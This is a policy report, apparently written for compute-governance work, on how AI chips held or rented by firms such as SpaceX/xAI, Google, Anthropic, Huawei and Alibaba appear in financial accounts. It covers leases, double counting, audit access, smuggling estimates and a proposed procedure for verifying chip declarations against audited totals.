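xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns, operates Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis where outside investors finance the chips. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan for a special-purpose vehicle to buy Nvidia chips for the site and rent them to xAI. According to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*, SpaceX's later filing for its share offering disclosed more than $20 billion in AI equipment lease obligations to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board.

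SpaceX treated some of these deals as failed sale-leasebacks. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. The sale fails if the investor never gains control of the equipment. The seller then keeps the equipment in its accounts and records the investor's money as a loan. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* puts the debt at about $9 billion. It explains that a subsidiary kept operational control of the GPUs, so Valor was in effect a secured lender. The article attributes this treatment to SpaceX's auditor, PwC, although a company's managers are responsible for its accounts.

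Valor's vehicle may therefore hold legal title to chips that SpaceX's accounts list as SpaceX's own. Whether a treaty attributed those chips to SpaceX or to Valor's vehicle would then depend on whether it used balance sheets or legal title. SpaceX accounted for chips this way in only some of the Valor deals, so its accounts could list chips from the other deals as leased assets, or omit them until their leases begin.

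In the offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX says it is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while also giving Anthropic access to capacity there and at the older Colossus site. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under contracts that run to May 2029, though either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Fortune reports roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus data centers. At Colossus 2, SpaceX and outside investors own the chips, SpaceX operates them, and both SpaceX and Anthropic use them. Anthropic need not record any of these chips as assets in its accounts if the contracts are for services or are short leases.

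### TPUs that Anthropic buys and TPUs it rents

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU v7 racks and then placed a second order for $11 billion, due for delivery in late 2026. Longport's description of a 400,000-chip sale implies a price of about $25,000 per chip. At that price, $21 billion would buy about 840,000 TPUs, equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. This estimate is rough because the price per chip in the second order may well be different.

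If Anthropic bought these racks outright, it owns them from delivery and should record them under property and equipment. Google designed the chip, but the racks would never have been part of Google's own property and equipment. SemiAnalysis expected Fluidstack, a cloud company, to install and look after the first 400,000 chips in data centers owned by other firms. Anthropic would then own and use the chips, but an inspector would find them in another firm's building, under Fluidstack's care.

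SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to rent another 600,000 TPUs through Google Cloud. Google would list those chips under its own property and equipment, and Anthropic would record a cost for using them. Two identical TPUs training the same Anthropic model could therefore appear in different companies' accounts.

Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google, but it planned to revisit this rule because of Broadcom's sales to Anthropic. Keeping the rule through 2026 would credit Google with the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic ordered, equal to almost 40 percent of the total computing power Epoch AI estimated Google held at the end of 2025.

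Some of Google's contracts to sell TPU systems include options that Alphabet accounts for as rights of return, so a TPU that has left Google's books could later come back onto them.

Google also owns part of one of its customers. Rijo reports that Alphabet's backlog of future revenue includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The other partner is the investment firm Blackstone, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If Alphabet doesn't consolidate Crux AI, its assets will include the value of its stake in the venture but not any TPUs it sells to it.

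### Google's GPUs at SpaceX

Google, which sells chips, also rents them. According to a regulatory filing described by Euronews (2026), it will have the use of 110,000 Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's data centers from October 2026 to June 2029. Google will pay $920 million a month, or about $30 billion over the 33 months. SpaceX didn't specify which data center Google would use, according to The Next Web.

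SpaceX's filing calls the contract a cloud service agreement, as TechRepublic's *Google-SpaceX $30B Compute Deal Raises Cloud Buyer Questions* points out. Alphabet seems to treat it as a lease. Its June report mentions a short-term lease, signed that month and due to begin in the third quarter, with a non-cancelable commitment of approximately $5.8 billion. Alphabet doesn't name the other party, but the terms fit:

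- SpaceX was to phase in the capacity through September at a reduced fee.
- Either side can give 90 days' notice after December 31, so Google is committed until about the end of March 2027.
- Six months at the full price, from October to March, cost 6 × $920 million, or $5.52 billion.
- That leaves about $0.3 billion for the months at a reduced fee.

If this inference is right, the contract can count as a lease of less than a year even though it runs to mid-2029, and Alphabet may keep such a lease off its balance sheet. American rules count only the period for which a lease is enforceable, and that period ends when both sides can cancel without a significant penalty. SpaceX or its financiers own the GPUs, SpaceX operates them, and Google uses them. Alphabet's accounts would show Google's right to use 110,000 GPUs only as a commitment in a note and then as an expense.

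A verifier also couldn't work out the number of GPUs from the total rent, because the rent per GPU varies. Google pays about $8,400 a month per GPU, while Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3,800. The chips Google rents may be newer, or it may have paid extra for capacity at short notice. Dividing Google's bill by Anthropic's rate would give 239,000 GPUs, more than twice the true number.

### Leases that have not begun

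A lease enters the accounts when the owner makes the asset available, not when the parties sign it. For a data center, that means a finished building with working power. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun, based on their latest filings in November 2026. Alphabet's total was $130.5 billion, up 53 percent in three months. Meta's rose 27.5 percent in one quarter.

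These sums are undiscounted totals of all future payments. Microsoft expects its leases to begin between its 2027 and 2034 fiscal years, and Meta expects its leases to begin between late 2026 and 2036. Most of the money is for buildings and power, so the total can't be converted into a number of chips. It is better evidence of where chips will go, and it shows verifiers that a growing share of the industry's chips will run in buildings owned by someone else.

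Alphabet also guarantees rent that other companies owe. These guarantees, or backstops, covered up to $48.0 billion of payments at the end of September, nearly three times as much as nine months earlier. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space, so it could gain a working data center it hadn't planned to build or rent. Little of this exposure is on the balance sheet. In June, Alphabet recorded a liability of $815 million against a maximum exposure of $43.8 billion.

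Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference on May 7, 2026 that data center financing was prompting many accounting questions from companies. *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (Iacone, 2026) reports York saying that one transaction can fall under several sets of rules, including those for leases and for investments in other entities. York wanted disclosures that show investors how the parts of a deal relate to each other. The article also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that most of the more than $1 trillion in commitments hyperscalers had announced was not on their balance sheets.

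York's remarks are staff guidance, not a new rule. If companies followed them, it would be much easier to trace a data center from its tenant to its financing vehicle and guarantor. But the disclosures probably still wouldn't include the number of chips, because investors can understand a deal without it.

### Counting a chip twice or not at all

Suppose a financing vehicle buys 10,000 H100s in finished servers for $410 million. It leases them to a cloud company for three years, and the cloud company rents the capacity to an AI developer. There are 10,000 chips, but a verifier who adds up the declarations could get four different totals:

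| What each company declares | Vehicle | Cloud company | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Chips it owns or leases | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Chips it owns, leases or uses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips in its property and equipment, if the two sides classify the lease differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row, where neither side lists the chips as equipment, can occur even when both sets of accounts are correct, because the lease rules set slightly different tests for the two sides. Suppose an insurer guarantees the vehicle a resale price for the chips. The vehicle counts that guarantee in its test and may conclude that it has financed a purchase, so it replaces the chips in its accounts with a sum due from the cloud company. The cloud company leaves the guarantee out of its own test and may conclude that it has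 an operating lease, which it records outside property and equipment.

The first row can also fall to zero if the vehicle is based in a country outside the agreement, because nobody asks it for a declaration and the other two companies can truthfully report that they own none of the chips. The same problem arises when Chinese firms rent capacity abroad.

The double count is harder to recognize in dollar figures. If the vehicle treats the deal as an operating lease, it keeps $410 million of equipment in its accounts. The cloud company might record a right-of-use asset of $240 million for the same chips. Adding the two gives $650 million, which at $41,000 per chip would suggest about 15,900 H100s, a number that no company in the chain holds.

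The two errors can also cancel out. If one batch of 10,000 chips is on two declarations and another batch of 10,000 is on none, the total of 20,000 is correct, and only comparing serial numbers would reveal the errors.

### Chips owned and chips used

Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and counts all the computing power they use for research, training and serving customers. The figures are for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

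| Developer | Estimated use | 90 percent interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

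OpenAI was probably the largest user, yet it owned very little of the hardware it used. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, around 15 percent of the world total in Epoch AI's ownership estimates. A declaration of owned chips would have listed almost none of these under their names. Google, by contrast, held about 5 million H100-equivalents, but DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, used less than a third of them. Cloud customers and Google's other AI services used much of the rest.

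The estimates of use rely on different evidence. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which grew a little over ninefold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, since newer chips do more computation per watt. No such disclosure exists for DeepMind, so Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other services. The top of the resulting interval is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times for SpaceXAI, which mostly ran its own data centers in 2025.

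An agreement that caps chip holdings requires figures on who owns the chips, and one that bans large training runs requires figures on who uses them. Neither set of figures can replace the other, because use can change much faster than ownership. By July 2026, SpaceX had agreed to rent about 435,000 GPUs to Anthropic and Google under contracts that did not change who owned them.

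## What Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese firms disclose

An agreement between the United States and China would need declarations from Chinese companies too, and some of these companies' accounts would help a verifier more than others. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, publishes no accounts, while Alibaba's filings resemble Microsoft's. Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chip, has no listed shares and has faced American export restrictions since 2019, yet it reports changes in its property in more detail than Alphabet does. However, an Ascend chip could be recorded in several different places in Huawei's accounts, and American audit inspectors have no right to check the audit.

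### Huawei's property note

Huawei publishes accounts partly because it sells notes on China's interbank bond market, which has its own disclosure rules. In its 2024 report to that market, Huawei listed RMB48 billion (about $7 billion) of outstanding notes. It also stated that it had pledged none of its inventory, equipment or unfinished construction as security, so its lenders, unlike CoreWeave's, probably have no list of its chips.

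Huawei produces two versions of its results. Its bond market report follows Chinese accounting standards, while its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2025 Annual Report), follows international ones. Revenue for 2024 was RMB849.8 billion in the bond market version and RMB862.1 billion in the international one, a difference of 1.4 percent that probably comes from classifying some income differently. The financial statements in the 2024 bond report take up about 170 pages. The whole 2025 annual report has 147 pages and uses the term "AI" 421 times, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*.

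International standards require the class-by-class reconciliation that Alphabet doesn't have to publish. Huawei's figures for 2025, at original cost and in billions of yuan, are:

| Item | All property | Electronic and other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening cost | 338.4 | 122.4 |
| Additions | + 46.4 | + 4.8 |
| Moved in from completed construction | 0 | + 18.5 |
| Disposals | − 9.7 | − 4.8 |
| Moved to inventory | − 0.5 | 0 |
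| Exchange rates and other adjustments | + 0.9 | + 0.6 |
| Closing cost | 375.5 | 141.5 |

Huawei presumably counts its servers as "electronic and other equipment", which cost $20.2 billion at the year-end exchange rate. The company added $3.3 billion of this equipment during the year and disposed of 3.9 percent of what it had at the start of the year. Outsiders can only guess at the equivalent additions and disposals for Alphabet.

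Huawei also reports depreciation for each class, which can be used to estimate how much of the equipment is old. It depreciates electronic equipment over two to five years. At the start of 2024, accumulated depreciation and write-downs for this class were RMB80.1 billion, and the depreciation charge for 2024 was RMB13.1 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.1 years, longer than Huawei's five-year maximum, most likely because a lot of equipment was fully depreciated but still on the books.

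By a rough calculation, about 44 percent of Huawei's equipment in this class, measured by cost, had no depreciation left in 2024. Equipment with a five-year life loses a fifth of its cost each year, so annual depreciation of RMB13.1 billion means that the equipment Huawei was still depreciating cost at most about RMB65 billion. The whole class cost RMB117 billion on average during 2024, which leaves about RMB51 billion fully depreciated. Allowing for resale values would lower the 44 percent slightly. A verifier who relied on net book value would miss all of the fully depreciated equipment, some of which may still be running.

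The weak point is the label "electronic and other equipment", which could include laptops, test instruments and office electronics as well as servers. Huawei doesn't say how much of each it has. It also gives no chip count, although its summary of the year reports more than 38 million car components shipped and 4 million Ascend developers. For the Ascend hardware itself, Huawei says only that customers have deployed its 384-chip "SuperPoD" system "at scale".

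### Alibaba's filings

Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and uses American accounting rules. Its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026) contains the annual report it filed with the SEC on Form 20-F, the form for foreign companies. The report is dated May 20, which is 50 days after Alibaba's fiscal year ended. Foreign companies don't have to file quarterly 10-Qs, but Alibaba publishes unaudited quarterly results.

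Alibaba's property note has a class called "computer equipment and software". Like Microsoft's class of the same name, it has the drawback of including software. Alibaba follows American accounting rules, so unlike Huawei, it doesn't have to publish additions and disposals for each class.

The accounts also include the assets of companies that Alibaba controls by contract but doesn't own. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so Chinese citizens own the companies that hold the licenses, and Alibaba consolidates those companies as variable interest entities. A declaration based on legal title could therefore attribute some servers to little-known companies, while one based on the balance sheet would attribute them to Alibaba.

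Alibaba's capex was RMB67.7 billion ($10.0 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, up 75 percent from a year earlier, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). In the third quarter it was RMB50.5 billion, up 60 percent, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (roughly, "Cloud profit doubles, ten billion for Qwen, Alibaba's Q3 capex RMB50.477 billion"). Capex for the two quarters equals 31 percent of the RMB380 billion Alibaba had said it would spend on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

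Alphabet's executives give a rough split of spending between servers and buildings, but Alibaba's announcement doesn't. Alibaba attributes the second-quarter increase to the timing of purchases, increased purchases of ordinary processors to support AI agents, and higher prices for many chip components. For all three reasons, AI chip numbers probably grew more slowly than spending. If prices had risen by 20 percent, for example, a 75 percent increase in spending would have bought only 46 percent more equipment.

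Alibaba also publishes its revenue from AI-related products, which was RMB17.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.6 billion at June's exchange rate. This is a weaker check on a chip count than CoreWeave's revenue, because CoreWeave sells little besides access to chips. When Epoch AI checked its CoreWeave count against revenue, it assumed that each GPU rents for $2 an hour and is in use 80 percent of the time. On those assumptions, one Hopper GPU earns about $3,500 a quarter, so Alibaba would need about 750,000 of them to earn its AI revenue. That is almost double Epoch AI's central estimate of all the Nvidia computing power that Chinese customers have bought through official channels. Some of the revenue must come from other chips, and some presumably comes from AI models and software.

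Like Google, Alibaba designs some of its own chips. Its subsidiary T-Head makes the Zhenwu line, and Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes T-Head as producing AI chips at scale for Alibaba's cloud. As with TPUs, the chips' recorded cost could be far below the price of comparable Nvidia chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba merged T-Head and the cloud business into one reporting segment, so chip transfers between them don't appear in its reported intersegment revenue.

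### Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

The table uses the same line items as the comparison of American hyperscalers, with a column for whether the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, can inspect each firm's audit.

| Company | Fiscal year ends | Capex figure | Class that holds servers | Does it isolate servers? | PCAOB access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | March 31 | Capital expenditures | Computer equipment and software | No, the class includes software | Yes |
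| Baidu | December 31 | Acquisition of fixed assets | Computer equipment | Nearly, but the class can include office computers | Yes |
| Tencent | December 31 | Capital expenditures | A class for computer equipment | No, the class can include other equipment | No |
| Huawei | December 31 | Additions in the property note | Electronic and other equipment | No, the class includes unspecified equipment | No |
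| ByteDance | Publishes no accounts | None | None | No | No |

Baidu's label is at least as informative as Meta's. But Baidu also designs its own AI chip, Kunlun, so its equipment costs are hard to convert into chip numbers. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong and follows international accounting standards, so its annual report has a reconciliation like Huawei's.

Among the companies that mainly use chips, ByteDance leaves the largest gap in disclosure. Press reports regularly name it as one of China's biggest buyers of AI hardware, but as a private company it has no duty to publish its accounts. Outsiders have to estimate its holdings from suppliers and news reports. A treaty body would have to obtain the accounts from ByteDance or the Chinese government, and would have no earlier published figures to compare them with.

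### Where an Ascend chip appears in Huawei's books

Google's purchases of TPUs appear in Broadcom's revenue, and Nvidia reports what it earns from data center chips. Huawei combines the roles of designer, seller and user in one set of accounts. Suppose it makes 10,000 Ascend chips at a cost of RMB50,000 each and sells them for RMB100,000. (Both prices are hypothetical.) The same chips could appear in four places:

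| Where the chips are | Where they appear in Huawei's accounts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's warehouse | Inventory | RMB500 million |
| A distributor's warehouse | Revenue and cost of sales | RMB1 billion of revenue, RMB500 million of cost |
| Huawei's own data center | Electronic and other equipment | RMB500 million |
| A laboratory that uses them up in testing | Research and development expense | RMB500 million |

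The amounts are too small to notice in any of the four. Huawei spent RMB192.3 billion on research and development in 2025, so RMB500 million would be about a quarter of one percent of that. Huawei includes Ascend sales in its ICT Infrastructure segment, which earned RMB375.0 billion and also covers mobile networks, optical equipment and data storage.

A sale in the accounts also doesn't mean that a customer is using the chip. Huawei usually sells to businesses through distributors and normally records the sale when the goods reach the distributor's chosen location. The chips could then stay in a warehouse for months. When Huawei builds a whole data center for a customer, it generally records the revenue in stages as work progresses, so the timing of revenue is a poor guide to when the chips arrived.

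Huawei's property note shows that the company moved RMB544 million of property into inventory in 2025. None of it was electronic equipment, so Huawei doesn't seem to have taken Ascend servers out of its own data centers to sell them. The note doesn't separately list transfers from inventory into Huawei's data centers, which would be more useful for tracking chips. Chips moved this way would be included in additions or unfinished construction.

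Huawei also discloses how much of its cloud business serves the rest of the company. The cloud segment earned RMB72.1 billion in 2025, of which RMB32.2 billion came from outside customers and the remaining 55 percent came from other parts of Huawei. A declaration that covered only the chips Huawei rents to customers could leave out more than half of its cloud.

Outsiders can use Broadcom's accounts to fill gaps in Google's disclosures, but they can't use the accounts of Huawei's manufacturing partners in the same way. Analysts generally believe SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces most new Ascend processors. SMIC publishes accounts in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but it doesn't name Huawei as a customer, and in 2022 it stopped breaking down its revenue by generation of manufacturing technology. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of that revenue comes from advanced AI chips rather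 than the simpler chips that make up most of SMIC's output.

### Who can inspect the audits

Huawei (2026) states that KPMG, one of the four largest international accounting networks, audited all the financial statements in its 2025 report. The bond market report names KPMG Huazhen, the network's member firm in mainland China, as the auditor.

KPMG may be looking for smaller errors than Alphabet's auditor is, because Huawei earns less. Huawei's pre-tax profit for 2025 was RMB81.4 billion, so the 5 percent rule of thumb would put the materiality threshold at RMB4.1 billion, or about $580 million. That would buy about 14,000 H100s in finished servers, compared with 194,000 for Alphabet. The threshold would be lower if KPMG left out a one-off gain of RMB16.9 billion connected with Huawei's earlier sale of part of its server business.

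In the United States, the PCAOB checks an audit firm's work by selecting some of its audits and reading the working papers, in which the auditors record what they tested and found. China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which now bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB can't inspect its auditor for two years in a row.

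The threat led China's securities regulator and finance ministry to sign an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022, and PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven, including all four of KPMG Huazhen's. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still be correct.

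In December 2022, the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for its inspections and withdrew its earlier finding against China. It can reinstate the finding if it loses access. Alibaba's shares were still trading in New York in August 2026, which suggests that China hasn't blocked inspections two years in a row.

The two sides described the deal differently, though both descriptions can be true. The PCAOB said it could choose any audit, see complete papers and question anyone involved. The Chinese regulator said American inspectors would receive the papers through Chinese authorities and conduct interviews with Chinese participation. The Chinese authorities' involvement may hardly matter for accounting inspections, but in a dispute over hidden chips, a witness might speak less freely with a government official in the room.

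Chinese law still limits what information can leave the country. Article 177 of the Securities Law forbids giving foreigners documents about securities business without official approval. Rules that took effect in March 2023 require auditors to keep working papers produced in mainland China on the mainland unless the authorities approve a transfer. The same rules require a company listing abroad to get approval before it gives its accountants anything that contains state secrets. If a company ran a secret cluster for the Chinese government, its auditor might therefore never see the relevant contracts. American law has a comparable loophole in section 13(b)(3), but it requires a written directive for each case.

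The 2022 agreement covers auditors of companies whose shares trade on American exchanges. It applies to Alibaba and Baidu but not to Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance or SMIC. American inspectors can ask for KPMG Huazhen's audit papers on a Chinese company listed in New York, but they have no right to see its papers on Huawei, even if the same accountants worked on both.

### Estimates of chips in China

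Most of what outsiders know about Chinese holdings comes from chip sellers, leaks and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the official Nvidia stock from Nvidia's revenue in China, including revenue from the H20, H800 and A800, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, and then adds 10 to 20 percent of the A100s sold before the first controls in 2022. The central estimate is 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad and can't tell which customers own them.

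Smuggled chips are much harder to count, and whoever holds them has a strong reason to keep them out of any published list. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 ranges from about 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the official estimate is right, smuggled chips made up between 43 and 80 percent of the Nvidia computing power in mainland China.

Epoch AI cites several pieces of evidence for continued smuggling:

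- After the US government blocked sales of the H20 in 2025, traders sold upwards of $1 billion of black-market chips in one quarter.
- The 2026 indictment of people affiliated with Super Micro alleges that they sent at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, of Nvidia servers to China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered.
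- Earlier research by Grunewald and Fist put the number of A100s and H100s smuggled in 2024 alone at more than 100,000.

The first two cases total at most about $3.5 billion. That would buy 85,000 H100s in finished servers, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents if smugglers spent it all on B300s at Epoch AI's price. Adding Grunewald and Fist's chips brings the total to roughly the bottom of the range, so much of the range reflects smuggling that nobody has documented case by case. Allowing for such smuggling is reasonable, since traders try not to leave documents, but the upper end of the range deserves less confidence than the lower end.

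The Megaspeed allegation also shows how company records could help. In that case, orders allegedly exceeded the chips on site, the closest thing in this field to a nuclear shipper-receiver difference. Anyone with the supplier's invoices and a physical count could find the same gap. The mainland buyer's accounts would help less, because the buyer could truthfully record the chips as "server equipment".

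Researchers estimate production of Huawei's Ascend chips from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that every large AI chip needs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its whole domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output.

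These estimates are useful for judging whether a declared national total is plausible. A Chinese declaration of 20 million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, for example, would be implausible. But a cap gives China a reason to declare too few chips, and an estimate of total production can't be used to identify which company has the missing ones.

### Huawei's Horinger data center

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented case of the company owning AI chips that it also made. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's data center directory (updated November 6, 2026), puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, with an estimated cost of $6.4 billion.

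| Date | What Epoch AI observed or expects | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 | $1.6 billion |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 | $3.3 billion |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 | $6.4 billion |
| December 2026 | Building 2 running (forecast) | 104,000 | $8.2 billion |
| February 2028 | Building 6 running (forecast) | 141,000 | $13.3 billion |

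The analysts look for finished structures and for the colored smears that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite images. They estimate power use from the cooling equipment. In March, a crane over Building 4 suggested that it was not yet open, but cars parked outside later helped persuade them that it was. They learned from a local government notice that Building 2 had completed its acceptance paperwork in September, a date they could not have gotten from images.

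Satellite images don't show what is in the racks, so the number of chips rests on assumptions. Epoch AI thinks the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and it assumes that about 76 percent of the rack space is occupied, a figure reported for the wider Horinger area. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 H100-equivalents to about 107,000. Horinger has about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, little more than half of Epoch AI's figure for the Stargate site in Texas. Applying the American ratio to a Chinese site like this one would therefore nearly double the estimate.

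Epoch AI estimated in an article published the same day that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is large for China but small compared with the leading American sites.

Huawei's accounts list RMB11.5 billion ($1.6 billion) of unfinished construction across the whole company at the end of 2025. Over the next eight months, the estimated cost of the operating part of Horinger grew by $4.8 billion. Part of the difference may be building shells that Huawei had already recorded under another asset class. Most of the rest was probably chips and servers that Huawei hadn't yet made or still held in inventory at the end of the year.

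Huawei's 2026 accounts will allow a better test. If Building 2 opens on schedule, Epoch AI's figures imply that $6.6 billion of data center will have started running at Horinger during the year. That is about RMB46 billion, as much as Huawei added to all its property in 2025, so the increase should be easy to find in the property note. A much smaller increase could have several explanations that the accounts alone couldn't distinguish: Epoch AI may have overestimated the site, somebody else may own part of it, or Huawei may record its own chips at a manufacturing cost far below the price Epoch AI assumed.

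### Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that are located abroad and don't appear in their accounts. Some reportedly rent advanced American chips from cloud companies overseas, which American export rules still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud. Epoch AI leaves rented computing power out of its ownership estimates, so its totals for China understate what Chinese developers can use.

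If Oracle owned 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rented them to ByteDance, Oracle's property note would include them in a much larger total. ByteDance would record the rent as an expense in accounts that nobody outside the company can read. An agreement would attribute the chips to Malaysia if it counted them by location and to the United States if it counted them by owner. Neither method would attribute them to China, although a Chinese company was training its models on them.

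ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless there is a "Know Your Customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. That seems right for rented chips. The cloud company already has the customer's contract and usage records, and it is the only party that an American regulator can easily compel.

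Chinese companies also own data centers abroad. Alibaba's consolidated accounts should include its servers wherever they are, while a national count would miss those in other countries. Its annual report describes plans for a global AI infrastructure network, but these may be scaled back. 饶 reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that rules on computing power were changing around the world and that the company might lower its long-term targets for building capacity.

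### Why Chinese companies might withhold chip numbers

Huawei's accounts don't include a chip count, but American hyperscalers don't publish theirs either, so the omission isn't suspicious in itself. Chinese companies have an extra reason not to disclose this information, since the United States could use it against them.

Huawei describes the effect of US trade restrictions in the notes to its accounts. The US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, a register of organizations that need a license to receive American technology, in May 2019. In August 2020 the department extended the restrictions to more goods made abroad. Huawei states that the restrictions have hurt its supplies and the sales of some products, and that its managers had to use significant judgment to estimate the effect. It doesn't name the affected suppliers or give a separate figure for the damage in that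 note. A list of the companies that make its chips and memory would help officials decide whom to restrict next.

Its customers face a similar risk. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could violate American export rules. It said Huawei had probably obtained them with American technology and without a license. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it. A Chinese bank that published the number of Ascend chips it owned would give the American government evidence for a possible case against the bank.

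The Chinese government can also argue that the locations and capacity of large data centers matter to national security, as American officials presumably would about their own. This is a fair objection to publishing a register, but a weaker one to showing it to inspectors in confidence, since nuclear operators already give the IAEA sensitive information on those terms.

Smuggled chips raise the hardest problem. Suppose a company in Shenzhen holds 5,000 H100s that it bought through a trader in Singapore. If it declared their serial numbers, Nvidia could identify the original buyer, and prosecutors could trace the resales from there. The company would lose its supplier and might be put on the Entity List itself. As long as declaring the chips could have these consequences, the company would have good reason to leave them out, even if it intended to stay within the agreement's cap.

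## How a declaration tied to audited accounts could work

A company could tie its compute declaration to its accounts by listing its chips one by one and showing that their recorded cost fits within its audited totals. Suppliers' shipping records would provide a second check, counted in chips instead of dollars, and inspectors would examine the hardware. No treaty or regulator uses the whole procedure today, though nuclear inspectors, export-control officials and accountants each use parts of it.

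### From the chip list to the audited total

1. The company lists every AI chip it owns, leases or operates on the last day of its financial year, with the model, serial number, site and legal owner. That date allows a comparison with audited balances, and naming the owner keeps three companies from counting one chip three times.
2. It matches each chip to a line in its fixed-asset register. Lines without AI chips need a specific label too, such as "storage servers". If one line covers a whole construction project, the company breaks it down using the invoices.
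3. It adds up the register and shows that the sum equals the audited total in its property and equipment note.
4. Suppliers give the treaty body the serial numbers of the chips they shipped. The body compares them with the company's receipts, much as the IAEA compares the sender's and receiver's figures for plutonium.
5. Inspectors check a random sample of the hardware.
6. The company explains every difference, and the treaty body reports whatever remains unexplained as a number of chips of each model.

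With specific labels, a company could no longer hide H100s under "server equipment". To hide them, it would have to label them falsely, for example as storage servers, and an auditor could disprove that by reading the invoice.

For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse intake records. They don't think anyone could follow every chip, because so many small resellers in different countries handle the chips. Governments in a treaty could order their own resellers to report, but this wouldn't cover resellers in countries outside the treaty.

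Chips that a company designs for itself need an independent record from further up the supply chain. Broadcom could report the TPUs it delivered to Google. Huawei has no outside seller for its Ascend chips, so the record would have to come from the factories that make them. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on building verification hardware into AI chips, proposes an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centers, with inspectors present during production.

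### One company's discrepancy

A hypothetical cloud company declares 20,000 H100s and 29,600 B300s on December 31. Its audited accounts put the cost of all its servers and network equipment, including equipment in storage, at $3.5 billion. The register breaks that total down as follows, with each H100 at $41,000 and each B300 at $43,000:

| Register lines | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Declared H100s | 820.0 |
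| Declared B300s | 1,272.8 |
| Ordinary and storage servers | 860.0 |
| Network equipment | 525.5 |
| "Server equipment", with no further description | 21.7 |
| Audited total | 3,500.0 |

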